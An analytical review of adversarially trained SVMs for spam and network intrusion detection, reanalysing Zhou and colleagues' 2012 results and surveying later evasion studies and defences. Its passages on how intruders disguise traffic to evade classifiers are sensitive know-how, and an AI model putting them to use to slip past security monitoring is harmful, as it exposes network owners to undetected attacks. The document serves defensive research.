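Zhou and colleagues' claim that the restrained AD-SVM "suffers no loss when there are no attacks" is true only at C_ξ = 0.1 and 0.3. At C_ξ = 0.9, its accuracy on unaltered pages is 0.822, compared with 0.871 for the ordinary SVM, so it makes over a third more errors.

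### False alarms behind the accuracy figures

Zhou and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, although false positives are "very undesirable" according to the UCI repository's notes on Spambase. Accuracy gives a false positive and a missed attack the same weight, so a filter's accuracy under attack can rise even if it blocks more legitimate mail.

The missing rates can be estimated from the results at f_attack = 1, because the formula above contains only p, the accuracy and the share of spam. On Webspam, the constant classifier's score of 0.606 means that one class makes up 60.6 percent of the pages, and that class must be spam. If benign pages were the larger class, the ordinary SVM's accuracy of 0.428 at f_attack = 1 would imply that the SVM flags 84 percent of them, which is impossible given its accuracy of 0.871 on unaltered data.

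With s = 0.606, accuracy at f_attack = 1 is 0.394 + 0.212p, where p is the false-alarm rate, so we can solve for p. The test does not alter benign points, so p is the same at every attack strength, and the remaining errors are missed spam. The estimates for Webspam are as follows.

| Training | Benign pages flagged | Spam caught, unaltered | Spam caught, f_attack = 0.5 | Spam caught, f_attack = 0.7 |
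|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 16% | 89% | 54% | 30% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 19% | 92% | 63% | 39% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 28% | 94% | 81% | 59% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 40% | 96% | 84% | 71% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 33% | 90% | 76% | 54% |

(The method assumes that each row describes similar classifiers throughout. For C_f = 0.5 it gives a detection rate slightly above 100 percent, so the runs behind that row must have varied from column to column.)

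The restrained SVM catches much more altered spam, but it flags far more legitimate pages. Part of this gain would also come from lowering an ordinary SVM's threshold. The trade looks good on Webspam mainly because most of its pages are spam. If spam made up 10 percent of the pages and all of it were altered at f_attack = 0.5, the rates above would give the ordinary SVM an accuracy of 81 percent and the restrained SVM with C_ξ = 0.5 only 73 percent. The restrained SVM comes out ahead only when spam exceeds about 32 percent. (Retraining on data with less spam would change both sets of rates.)

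The same calculation gives a more favourable result for Spambase, where spam is the minority and accuracy at f_attack = 1 is therefore 0.606 − 0.212p. The estimated false-alarm rates are 7 and 9 percent for the two runs of the ordinary SVM and between 4 and 13 percent for the AD-SVMs, where they do not rise as the assumed attack gets stronger. These estimates are less precise, since an error of 0.005 in accuracy shifts them by more than two percentage points. Still, at f_attack = 0.7 the ordinary SVM catches about a third of the spam, while the restrained SVM with C_δ = 0.5 catches nearly two thirds at a similar false-alarm rate.

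Moving the ordinary SVM's boundary could not have achieved that, because a lower threshold flags more of everything. The AD-SVM probably relied on different features. (Another possibility is that the two software packages scaled the features differently.)

### Is restrained training more robust?

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues say the restrained AD-SVM has "more robust overall performance under a wide range of attack parameters". One way to test this is to average each classifier's accuracy over the four informative attack strengths, from 0 to 0.7, and compare each model's worst and best settings.

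| Dataset | Ordinary SVM | Free-range, worst to best setting | Restrained, worst to best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, well separated | 0.81 | 0.50–0.98 | 0.84–0.98 |
| Simulated, overlapping | 0.77 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.77–0.77 |
| Spambase | 0.78–0.79 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Webspam | 0.70–0.71 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.74–0.78 |

The conclusion holds on Webspam, where even the worst restrained setting beats the best free-range one. On Spambase the two perform nearly equally, and the restrained results depend slightly more on the setting. On the overlapping simulated data, restrained training has almost no effect, so it does no harm, but a well-chosen free-range SVM is better.

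No tested setting of the restrained model led to a collapse, which is its main advantage, but the choice of settings partly explains this. A free-range attack with C_f = 0.9 can push every feature nearly to the edge of its valid range. On Webspam, the restrained SVMs all had C_δ = 1, so absent byte values stayed absent. Zhou and colleagues thus tested the free-range model at its most extreme but the restrained model only in its mildest form. They also tried no C_f below 0.1, although accuracy on unaltered pages was already falling at that value.

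### An attacker who ignores the classifier

The test attack matches the restrained model more closely than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they say they "intentionally designed" it to match neither model, so as not to bias the results. The test moves each malicious point in a straight line toward a benign point, as the restrained model assumes. With C_δ = 0, C_ξ = f_attack and the same target, that model allows exactly this move. In the experiments, training used the benign centroid as the target, while testing used random benign points. But random benign points average out to the centroid, so the centre of the malicious class moves straight toward the target used to train the restrained SVM.

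The free-range model with C_f = f_attack also allows every such move, provided the values lie within their valid ranges, but it prepares the classifier for many moves that never occur in the test, including moves away from the benign data. A test in which the attacker pushed features past the benign values might have favoured free-range training.

The test also lacks an attacker who adapts to the classifier. With a linear classifier, an altered message's score always lies between those of the original and the legitimate message it imitates, so the spam never looks more innocent than real mail. A spammer who knows the weights can do better by adding every word that lowers the score. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) simulates such a spammer, who looks for the lowest-scoring version of a message that can be made by changing at most a set number of words. Both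 AD-SVMs train against this kind of attacker, but the 2012 experiments don't test them against one.

A perfectly informed attacker may be too strong a test. In an experiment with human subjects, *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) found that people were much less successful than automated attacks at evading a filter. A blind move toward legitimate mail is a reasonable model of a spammer who copies ordinary text without knowing whether it will get past the filter.

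Some of the simulated changes would be hard for a spammer to make. According to the UCI repository, the word "george" and the area code 650 indicate legitimate mail in Spambase because the legitimate messages came from particular people's work and personal mail. Moving spam toward those messages adds such words, which assumes the spammer knows who will receive it. The simulation also dilutes the sales pitch at the same rate as it adds innocent content.

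### Choosing the constants

For the free-range model, Zhou and colleagues recommend C_f ≤ 0.3. For the restrained model, they recommend C_δ ≤ 0.5 or C_ξ ≥ 0.5, depending on which constant the designer tunes. They say the designer can choose between the two by cross-validation on the initial data, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and checking the result on the rest. They derived these limits from the test results above and did not confirm them separately.

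The limits are rough. C_δ = 0.1 satisfies the rule but lowers accuracy on unaltered data from 1.000 to 0.878 on the first simulated set and from 0.884 to 0.836 on Spambase. On Webspam, every setting with C_ξ ≥ 0.5 lowers accuracy on unaltered pages. For the free-range model, C_f = 0.3 is too cautious a limit on the first simulated set, where accuracy against the 0.7 attack is 0.641 with C_f = 0.3 and 0.930 with C_f = 0.5. The same limit is too generous on Webspam, where C_f = 0.3 lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points before any attack. The effect of a given C_f varies this much because the value at which training collapses depends on the class averages.

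Zhou and colleagues also describe a procedure in which the designer asks domain experts which attacks are plausible, simulates them in cross-validation, and finds a starting value that works against them. The designer then assumes gradually stronger attacks and stops just before performance deteriorates. Deciding which performance to watch is difficult, since the best C_ξ on Webspam rises from 0.1 with no attack to 0.3 at f_attack = 0.3, 0.7 at f_attack = 0.5 and 0.9 at f_attack = 0.7. The procedure therefore depends on estimates of how strong and how common attacks will be.

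For Webspam, an estimate of the share q of spam pages that are altered could help in choosing between the ordinary and restrained SVMs. If those pages are altered at f_attack = 0.5 and the rest are unaltered, the ordinary SVM's accuracy is 0.871 − 0.212q, and that of the restrained SVM with C_ξ = 0.5 is 0.855 − 0.083q. The restrained SVM is more accurate once q exceeds about 12 percent, or 35 percent with C_ξ = 0.9. Both thresholds are higher if a false alarm is worse than a missed spam page.

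### Replications and later tests on spam

As of December 2026, no independent replication of the AD-SVM results on spam appears to have been published. The closest work is the companion paper mentioned above, in which Zhou and colleagues applied almost the same attack, with some random noise added, to a relevance vector machine, a probabilistic relative of the SVM. They used the same two spam collections but did not compare the results with an AD-SVM.

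In these experiments, the ordinary SVM's accuracy on Spambase at f_attack = 0.3 was 0.625, compared with about 0.81 in the AD-SVM experiments. The noise and the smaller training sample (5 percent of the available half instead of 10 percent) may account for some of the difference, but the one-class SVM scored 0.685, almost the same as before. The ordinary SVM's performance, and therefore the size of any improvement over it, evidently depends heavily on details of the set-up.

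Other researchers have used Spambase to attack ordinary SVMs. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) trained linear and nonlinear SVMs, among other classifiers, and evaded all of them with an attack designed to need few queries. Running that attack against an AD-SVM would add an attacker that responds to the classifier, which the 2012 test lacks.

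Kantarcioglu and Xi later made a milder claim in their tutorial slides, describing the AD-SVM as more resilient than other SVMs to "modest attacks". That fits the Webspam results, where no AD-SVM scored above 0.671 at f_attack = 0.7.

Recent tests of related methods have moved away from randomly splitting a single collection, which puts old and new spam from the same sources in both halves. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) uses four e-mail collections to examine whether training against an adaptive spammer makes a filter less dependent on quirks of its training collection, such as the word "george".

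Benfield and colleagues split their data by time so that the later spam contained changes real spammers had made. They used 68,338 e-mails from 1993 to 2006, training on the earliest 2,000 and testing on the rest year by year. A logistic regression classifier (another linear method) trained without an adversary generally got worse over the years. Classifiers trained against a simulated spammer beat it in every test year, whether or not the spammer had to keep his messages similar to the originals. Requiring similarity improved the results only slightly, but it made them much more consistent across 100 random starting points for the training algorithm. The median result was worst with the loosest similarity requirement.

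Benfield and colleagues also scored their classifiers with a measure called P4 instead of accuracy. If TP and TN are the numbers of correctly labelled spam and legitimate messages, and FP and FN the numbers of false alarms and misses, then

P4 = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)).

A filter that flags everything has TN = 0 and so a P4 of zero, whereas its accuracy on Webspam is 0.606.

These experiments support the idea behind the restrained attack but are not evidence for the 2012 formula, because Benfield and colleagues used a different classifier, a different limit on movement and no fixed target. For the main comparison, they also tried several settings and plotted the best classifier for each year, so a designer who has to choose a setting in advance can expect somewhat worse performance.

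## What is known about intrusion detection

Zhou and colleagues give intrusion detection as a motive in the first sentence of their introduction, but they tested their AD-SVMs only on simulated points, e-mails and web pages. A search for later tests of either AD-SVM on network traffic found none. The most relevant evidence comes from researchers who attacked ordinary SVMs and other classifiers with disguised traffic.

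A network intrusion detector usually classifies flows, not single packets. A flow is one exchange between two machines, and its features include duration, protocol, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. An intruder evades the detector by changing the traffic so that these features look legitimate while the attack still works.

### Ordinary SVMs against disguised attacks

Homoliak, Malinka and Hanacek (2020), in *ASNM Datasets*, attacked vulnerable servers in a virtual network while disguising the traffic. For one dataset, they wrapped the attacks in ordinary web traffic (tunnelling). For another, they changed how the packets travelled, for example by splitting, resending, corrupting or reordering them. These attacks still worked, and the simulated intruders then typed about ten commands on each machine they had taken over.

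Homoliak and colleagues then trained three classifiers on legitimate traffic and undisguised attacks: an SVM with a curved boundary, a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier. All three performed well on more traffic of the same kind. But they misclassified most of the tunnelled attacks as legitimate traffic, and their detection rates fell by more than 30 percent. On the dataset with altered packets, the SVM's detection rate fell the most. Homoliak and colleagues suspect it had fitted its training data too closely. They had also chosen the features to suit naive Bayes, although choosing them separately for each classifier gave much worse results.

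Adding disguised attacks to the training data helped the SVM detect more attacks in the tunnelling data without raising more false alarms, but only after Homoliak and colleagues had also chosen new features. With the old features, all three classifiers still had high false-alarm rates. The SVM was the weakest of the three with either set of features. On the other dataset, training on disguised attacks helped most of the classifiers detect many more attacks, but false alarms rose slightly.

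This is evidence for retraining on known disguises, not for worst-case training. The test data contained the same kinds of disguises as the training data, whereas an AD-SVM must handle disguises that are absent from its training data. Because the same datasets label legitimate traffic, plain attacks and disguised attacks separately, a researcher could test this directly by training an AD-SVM on the legitimate traffic and plain attacks, then testing it on the disguised ones.

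In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues altered malicious flows until neural networks classified them as benign, then checked whether other classifiers also misclassified those flows. They used two older benchmarks. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset and has 41 features per connection, while UNSW-NB15 is a later collection of simulated attacks. One of their two methods tailored the changes to each flow, altering about four features on average in an example run on NSL-KDD. The other made the same changes to every flow, altering six features on NSL-KDD and nine on UNSW-NB15.

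Of the flows that fooled a neural network, the following shares also fooled an SVM. Each range covers five neural networks.

| Changes | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to each flow | 34–55% | 48–81% |
| The same for every flow | 82–93% | 96–100% |

These figures may include flows that the SVM missed before anyone altered them, so they are not drops in the detection rate. Even unaltered attacks in NSL-KDD are hard to detect. In the example run, the neural network missed 2,532 of 6,416, or 39 percent.

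Changing every flow in the same way resembles the free-range attack, which pushes all malicious points toward one corner of the box. The high success rates suggest that this part of the free-range model is more realistic for traffic features than it may seem. But the attack changed only a few features of each flow, while both AD-SVMs are trained against changes to all of them.

### Evidence from other classifiers

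SVMs may be easier to evade than some alternatives. When Sheatsley and colleagues made the same changes to every flow, the flows that fooled a neural network also fooled decision trees in 16 to 50 percent of cases on NSL-KDD and 13 to 29 percent on UNSW-NB15.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi found a similar pattern on CICIDS2017, a more recent dataset of simulated office traffic. They tested four classifiers, none of them an SVM, against attackers who could not see inside them. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, stayed stable under every attack, while one of two neural networks degraded severely. Logistic regression, which has a flat boundary like a linear SVM, gave mixed results depending on the attack's strength. A random forest would therefore be a useful baseline for testing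 an AD-SVM on traffic.

Other reported losses in detection are large but hard to compare. Alasad, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review*, cite evasion rates of up to 90 percent for detectors that protect networks of internet-connected devices. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which changing the contents of packets cut detection from 99.9 to 70 percent. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this attack especially realistic because the attacker knew only some of the detector's features and changed the traffic itself.

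The choice of data also limits what these studies show. Pacheco and Sun note that most research on evading intrusion detectors has used NSL-KDD or its 1999 predecessor, and Apruzzese and colleagues call the 1999 data outdated.

### What an intruder can know

Apruzzese and colleagues judge attacks by five powers an attacker may have: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to change either the traffic or only the numbers computed from it. The intruder they consider most realistic already controls a machine inside the network, can change its traffic, and can guess some of the features. This intruder has no access to the training data or the model, because the detector is among the best-protected machines in the network, and receives no feedback, because the detector's alerts go to administrators.

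Few experiments match this description. Apruzzese and colleagues list 39 attack scenarios from research published up to March 2021. The researchers changed the traffic itself in only five of these scenarios, and checked that the altered samples were still valid attacks in only 17.

Training against an attacker who responds perfectly to the classifier's weights is more pessimistic for intrusion than for spam. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer could send thousands of test messages, but an intruder who sent that many probes would risk setting off other alarms. An intruder has better chances if the organisation uses a commercial detector that he can buy and study, or a system that automatically blocks suspicious traffic and so reveals which flows it caught. Apruzzese and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Wu and colleagues let an attacker see a botnet detector's verdicts. The attacker's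 traffic got past the detector in almost 80 percent of cases, after only dozens of attempts.

The restrained model's assumption about benign data is easier to defend, because an intruder who controls a machine inside the network can watch its legitimate traffic and imitate it. But the average of all benign traffic may be a poor target to imitate, as with mail that falls into separate groups. An intruder tunnelling an attack through encrypted web traffic would do better to imitate the average benign web flow.

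### Which limits the constants can express

Setting the constants separately for each feature can show which features an intruder cannot change, but not how features depend on each other. Under the free-range model, it also cannot limit a feature to changes in one direction.

Sheatsley and colleagues give round-trip time, which depends on the network, as an example of a feature the intruder cannot control. Setting C_f in the free-range model, or C_ξ in the restrained model, to zero for such a feature represents this constraint exactly.

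Preventing an attacker from changing some features does not guarantee protection. Sheatsley and colleagues also made random sets of features unchangeable and repeated their tailored attack on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. The success rate did not fall markedly until the attacker was limited to about 12 of the 41 features, and with five it was still just under 50 percent. The network had no information about which features would stay fixed. An AD-SVM with the right constants might do better because it could rely more on those features, but the experiment did not test this.

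An intruder can add delays to lengthen a flow but may be unable to shorten it, because the attack takes a certain time. Suppose durations range from 0 to 60 seconds and an attack takes 2 seconds. With C_f = 0.5, the free-range model allows any duration from 1 to 31 seconds. No single value of C_f rules out durations under 2 seconds while still allowing longer ones.

Two constants for each feature would solve this:

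−C⁻_j (x_ij − xmin_j) ≤ δ_ij ≤ C⁺_j (xmax_j − x_ij).

If C⁻_j is zero, the duration can only rise. In the free-range training program, C⁻_j replaces C_f in the terms with u_ij, and C⁺_j replaces it in the terms with v_ij. The program stays convex. If the classifier treats long flows as suspicious, the penalty for the duration weight is zero, because the intruder cannot shorten his flow.

The restrained model limits movement to one direction, but that direction depends on the target. If the target is the average benign flow, which lasts 12 seconds, a 2-second attack can only get longer and a 40-second attack can only get shorter. To rule out shortening, the designer has to set the allowed fraction a_ij to zero for every attack that lasts longer than the target, which requires a separate value for each flow as well as each feature. Even then, the model does not cover an intruder who extends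 a flow beyond 12 seconds.

The number of bytes in a flow equals the number of packets times their mean size, but both attack models let these three values change independently. For example, a flow of 10 packets of 100 bytes each has a value of 1 for all three features if packets are counted in tens, mean size is in hundreds of bytes and total size is in thousands of bytes. If each feature ranges from 0 to 3 and C_f = 0.5, each can move to any value from 0.5 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives total size a weight of −1, mean size a weight of 1 and the number of packets a weight of 0.

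The free-range attacker doubles the total size to 2,000 bytes and halves the mean packet size to 50 bytes, which lowers the score by 1.5. But this would take 40 packets, and the limit is 20. Within the same limits, a real intruder can lower the score by at most 1, by sending 20 packets of 100 bytes. Adjusting the constants to exclude the impossible combinations would also exclude possible ones, because each constant limits one feature regardless of the others.

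Ties between features make the free-range SVM more cautious than necessary, but its worst-case score is still a valid lower bound as long as the box contains every flow the intruder can produce. In the restrained model, ties can also make the bound fail. If the target has more packets than the attack but fewer bytes, an intruder who adds packets also adds bytes, which moves the packet count toward the target and the byte count away from it. The restrained model does not allow this.

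Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *MANDA*, include such ties when they describe an attack on an intrusion detector. Like Zhou and colleagues, they give each feature a range and a limit on how much it can change, but they also use functions that link one feature to another. An AD-SVM could include some ties and still have a convex training problem. If one feature is the sum of two others, as total packets is the sum of the packets sent in each direction, the designer can add that equation to the attacker's problem, which remains a linear program. Taking logarithms turns the product of packets and mean size into a sum, provided no value is zero. A simpler option is to leave out the mean size, though this loses any information it adds.

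A network flow's protocol limits which values its other features can take. In one of Sheatsley and colleagues' examples, an attack changes a flow's service from TFTP, which uses UDP, to FTP, which uses TCP. Their algorithm then has to switch the protocol to TCP and set to zero every feature that does not occur in TCP flows. The box in the free-range model, by contrast, includes flows that are half TCP and half UDP.

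To handle this, a designer could give each malicious flow a separate box for each protocol the intruder could use, and apply the hinge loss to the lowest score across all the boxes. This adds constraints, but the problem stays convex. The boxes should still exclude changes that would make the attack fail. Sheatsley and colleagues' altered flows often had IRC, a chat protocol, as their service, but an intruder who needs to attack a web server cannot switch to a chat server.

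The network sets some limits on the ranges. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes and that some flow recorders cap the duration. Recordings of real disguised attacks could help set the constants within those ranges. If a disguise lengthens a 2-second attack to 8 seconds and the range ends at 60, the duration has moved 6/58 of the distance to the end of the range, so C⁺ should be at least 0.10 for that feature.

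### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that, of 1,000,000 flows, 1,000 are malicious and 999,000 are benign. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent flags 999 of the benign flows. If more cautious training raises the rate to 1 percent, it flags 9,990.

Suppose the intruders disguise every attack, and the ordinary detector catches 60 percent of them while the cautious one catches 90 percent.

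| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| Cautious | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |

The cautious detector catches 300 more attacks but raises about 30 extra false alarms for each one. Even if it caught all 1,000 attacks, only 9 percent of its alarms would be real. If the intruders disguise only a fifth of their attacks, and the two detectors do equally well on the rest, the cautious detector catches only 60 more attacks and raises about 150 extra false alarms for each.

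In general, the number of extra false alarms for each extra attack caught is

(rise in false-alarm rate / rise in detection rate) × (1 − π)/π,

where π is the malicious share of the traffic. At π = 0.1 percent, the last factor is 999. If the staff who check the alarms will accept ten extra false alarms for each extra attack caught, a gain of 30 percentage points in detection justifies a rise of only 0.3 points in the false-alarm rate. The restrained SVM's estimated false-alarm rate on web spam was 12 points higher than the ordinary SVM's at C_ξ = 0.5. The same rise here would add about 120,000 false alarms.

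Test datasets can hide this increase in false alarms because they contain too many attacks. Homoliak and colleagues' tunnelling data have about 55 malicious connections for every 100 legitimate ones, and they note that the ratio in practice is usually several orders of magnitude lower. At the dataset's ratio, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent adds only about 16 false alarms per 1,000 attacks, compared with 8,991 in the example above.

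Add-on defences can also wrongly reject a lot of unaltered traffic. Wang and colleagues built a separate detector that looks for altered inputs before the intrusion detector classifies them. Against the strongest attack they tried on NSL-KDD, it caught 98.41 percent of the altered inputs with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. At that rate, in a network with a million flows, almost all of them unaltered, it would wrongly reject about 50,000.

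Zhou and colleagues suggest adding cost-sensitive metrics to their learning models in future work. An operator can already adjust b after training, until the classifier flags an acceptable share of a separate sample of benign traffic. Setting both the ordinary SVM and the AD-SVM to flag 0.1 percent of that traffic would also show how much the AD-SVM's weights help, apart from its more cautious threshold. This comparison needs a lot of benign traffic, because 0.1 percent of 10,000 flows is only ten false alarms, and chance could easily change that number by a third.

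## Later alternatives: attack costs, curved boundaries and mixed classifiers

Even with separate constants for every feature, an AD-SVM simplifies the problem in four ways: the attacker moves as far as the limits allow without penalty, the boundary is flat, the designer has to guess one strength of attack in advance, and the limits on different features do not affect each other. Later work offers an alternative to each, but none of the tests described below includes an AD-SVM as a baseline, so they can show that a method beats an ordinary SVM but not that it beats the 2012 learners.

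### An attacker who weighs costs

A spammer has no reason to damage a message that the filter will block anyway. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, model an attacker who looks for the cheapest version x′ of his message x that the classifier accepts:

minimise over x′:  Σ_j a_j |x′_j − x_j|  subject to a score of at most zero,

where a_j is the cost of changing feature j. If the cheapest version costs more than his budget, he sends the original. In a second model, he trades a lower score against a higher cost, but again changes nothing if he cannot get through.

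In the spam filter from the earlier sections, the original message scores 2. Suppose removing "prize" costs 5, removing "click" costs 3 and adding an office word costs 1. The cheapest way to lower the score to zero is to add four office words, which costs 4. A spammer with a budget of 3 therefore leaves the message unchanged, the filter blocks it, and the hinge loss is zero. With a worst-case SVM, the loss would be 0.5, because it is calculated as if he had added three office words, even though the filter would still block the message.

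This realism makes training harder. Suppose the spammer has a budget of 4 and gets through with a score of zero, for a hinge loss of 1. If the learner now raises b from −1 to −0.9, four words leave a score of 0.1 and a fifth would exceed his budget, so he gives up and the loss drops to zero. A convex function cannot jump like this, so a standard solver is no longer guaranteed to find the best boundary.

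The cost of removing "prize" also depends on what can replace it. In their 2014 paper on the same game, *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable words, such as "money" and "cash" or "clearance" and "claerance", and let the spammer swap words within a group at no cost. They trained four kinds of classifier on the Enron e-mails, a public collection from the energy company, using between 5 and 1,000 word features. The classifiers tended to need more features to reach their lowest error when spammers could alter their messages than when they could not. A filter that relies on a few words is easy to evade with synonyms or misspellings, which is a concern for AD-SVMs because their training tends to produce sparse weights.

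### Solving the game exactly

The learner in the 2014 paper minimises

α × (hinge loss on benign messages) + (1 − α) × (hinge loss on spam after the spammers' replies) + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

The constant α sets the relative importance of false alarms and missed spam, which the AD-SVM objective cannot adjust. The last term favours sparse weights.

To express the spammers' replies as constraints, Li and Vorobeychik start from a list of possible disguises. One set of yes-or-no variables records which disguise each spammer uses, and another records which disguises get past the current boundary. Linear constraints make each spammer choose the lowest-cost disguise that gets through, or keep the original if that disguise exceeds his budget. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and such programs can take very long to solve.

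Li and Vorobeychik use two shortcuts to make this program manageable. They sort the spam into 100 clusters and model one spammer for each, and they start with only a few random disguises. After solving the program, they compute each spammer's reply to the new weights, add it to the list of disguises and solve again, until the list stops growing. The program is exact for a given list of disguises and spammers, but the whole procedure is not, because both the clustering and the search for replies are approximate. In their 2014 paper, they claim only that the solution is locally optimal.

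For the Enron tests, Li and Vorobeychik used five splits of the data, each with 3,172 training and 2,000 test messages, half of them spam. They replaced every test spam message with the best disguise a simulated spammer could find within limits on cost and on the number of queries to the filter. Their program had a lower error rate than an ordinary SVM and two of Brückner and Scheffer's game-based classifiers. It also outperformed them on internet advertisements and on the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had used. In the 2018 paper, it outperformed an SVM with an ℓ∞ penalty too, a harder test because that penalty suits an attacker with a limited total budget. Li and Vorobeychik mention the AD-SVM as related work but did not test it.

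These comparisons favour the new method because the program trains against the same simulated spammer used in the test. The program also handles only about 10 to 30 features, according to *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, so it could not use all 57 in Spambase.

### Retraining until the attacker runs out of replies

The retraining framework replaces the large program with a loop:

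1. Train any classifier on the original data.
2. Find the attacker's best reply to it for each malicious training point.
3. Add the replies that are new to the training data, labelled malicious, and train again.
4. Stop when there are no new replies.

In the experiments where the loop reached this point, it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

When the loop stops, the training data contain the attacker's best reply to the final classifier for every malicious point. The training loss therefore includes the loss from those replies, plus the losses from the original points and earlier replies, none of which can be negative. So the training loss is an upper bound on the loss that the attacker can cause on the training data. The proof requires an attacker model that always finds the best reply. Many attack models have no fast method for finding it, so a real attacker may find a better reply than the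 simulated one.

The bound can be loose because one malicious point may count many times, once for each reply. In the one-feature example with a malicious point at 8, a benign point at 2 and a free-range attack with C_f = 0.8, retraining only on the moved point never settles, but the loop keeps the original point too. The first attack adds a copy at 1.6, and an SVM trained on all three points learns w = 0. No attack can then change the score, so the loop stops at the correct weight. But with two malicious points and one benign point, the best b is 1, and the classifier flags everything. Giving the added copies less weight would restore the balance but invalidate the proof.

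On Enron data with 30 binary features, the loop was much faster than the exact program and had nearly as high an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of spam caught. With 2,000 word-frequency features, a retrained linear SVM performed almost equally well however easy it was for the spammer to make changes, while an ordinary SVM did much worse when changes were easy. The framework's developers also report that retraining did no significant harm when nobody attacked, but that test used images of handwritten digits, which are easier to separate than e-mail.

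A designer rarely knows an attacker's costs, so the developers also tested what happens when the assumed costs are wrong. They trained against a spammer whose costs rose exponentially with the distance moved and tested against one whose costs rose with the square of that distance. The retrained classifiers still resisted the attack. This mistake is fairly mild, since both spammers prefer small changes and know the classifier. Li and Vorobeychik report considerable robustness to several other wrong assumptions.

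Ke and colleagues asked people to rewrite ten spam and phishing e-mails to get past an SVM, and built a model of how they did it. An SVM retrained on the model's output caught significantly more of the e-mails that people had rewritten. The sample of ten e-mails is small, but the result suggests that training can help even when it simulates imperfect attackers instead of optimal ones.

### Curved boundaries

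A flat boundary leaves an unlimited region on the benign side, most of it far from any legitimate input, while a curved boundary can enclose the legitimate data. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) recommends choosing a kernel, the function that determines how the boundary can curve, that allows such an enclosure, and penalizing the two kinds of error unequally. Tests on spam and malicious PDF files supported the advice.

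With a curved boundary, the sign of a single weight no longer determines the attacker's best move, because raising a feature may lower the score at some points and raise it at others. The closed forms for the free-range and restrained attacks therefore do not apply.

In their companion paper on the relevance vector machine (RVM), Zhou and colleagues simulate the attack by changing the kernel. An RVM scores an input by its similarity to a small number of training points. The similarity of points x_i and x_j is

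K_ij = exp(−Σ_k η_k (x_ik − x_jk)²),

where η_k sets how much a difference in feature k matters. If η_k falls to zero, the points look the same on that feature, as if an attacker had copied the value from one to the other. During training, Zhou and colleagues alternate between fitting the classifier's weights w_j and moving each η_k a few small steps in the direction that makes malicious points harder to recognise.

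The final formula in their derivation does not do this. Let σ_i be the predicted probability that point i is malicious, with y_i = 1 for malicious points and 0 for benign ones. The step they describe is proportional to

Σ_i Σ_j |y_i − σ_i| w_j K_ij (x_ik − x_jk)².

The printed formula has −(y_i − σ_i) in place of |y_i − σ_i|, which reverses the sign for malicious points. The printed version is the ordinary gradient, so following it would fit the kernel to the data instead of simulating an attack. The code used in the experiments may not contain this mistake.

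This alternating search can end at a poor solution, so Zhou and colleagues train many RVMs, keep those whose predictions are more certain for malicious points than for benign ones, and combine their predictions by vote. The table gives error rates under their noisy version of the AD-SVM test attack.

| Dataset | f_attack | RVM ensemble | Ordinary RVM | Ordinary SVM | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
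| Simulated | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0105 | 0.0059 |
| Simulated | 0.5 | 0.1435 | 0.2542 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 |
| Simulated | 0.7 | 0.3205 | 0.4305 | 0.4355 | 0.5000 |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.3158 | 0.3875 | 0.3641 | 0.3127 |
| Spambase | 0.5 | 0.3368 | 0.3775 | 0.3793 | 0.3248 |
| Spambase | 0.7 | 0.3438 | 0.3899 | 0.4149 | 0.3555 |
| Webspam | 0.1 | 0.2426 | 0.2355 | 0.2725 | 0.3155 |
| Webspam | 0.5 | 0.3373 | 0.4541 | 0.5604 | 0.5945 |
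| Webspam | 0.7 | 0.4945 | 0.5560 | 0.6061 | 0.6009 |

The ensemble beats the ordinary SVM in every row, but its results on real data are weak in absolute terms. On Spambase, a filter that calls every message legitimate has an error rate of 0.394, only about six percentage points worse than the ensemble at f_attack = 0.5. On Webspam at f_attack = 0.7, flagging every page would have been better than any of the four classifiers.

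Part of the improvement may also come from the selection rule rather than the kernel. The rule keeps only the RVMs whose predictions are more certain for malicious points, which favours boundaries close to the benign data, and Zhou and colleagues found that a stricter rule brought larger gains. They did not test the selection rule and the changing kernel separately.

An indirect comparison gives no reason to prefer the ensemble's curved boundary when a flat boundary separates the classes well. On the well-separated simulated data in the AD-SVM paper, the ordinary SVM's error at f_attack = 0.5 was also about 0.25. The best AD-SVM reduced it to 0.001, compared with 0.1435 for the ensemble. However, the datasets were not identical, and the AD-SVM figure is the best result from many settings.

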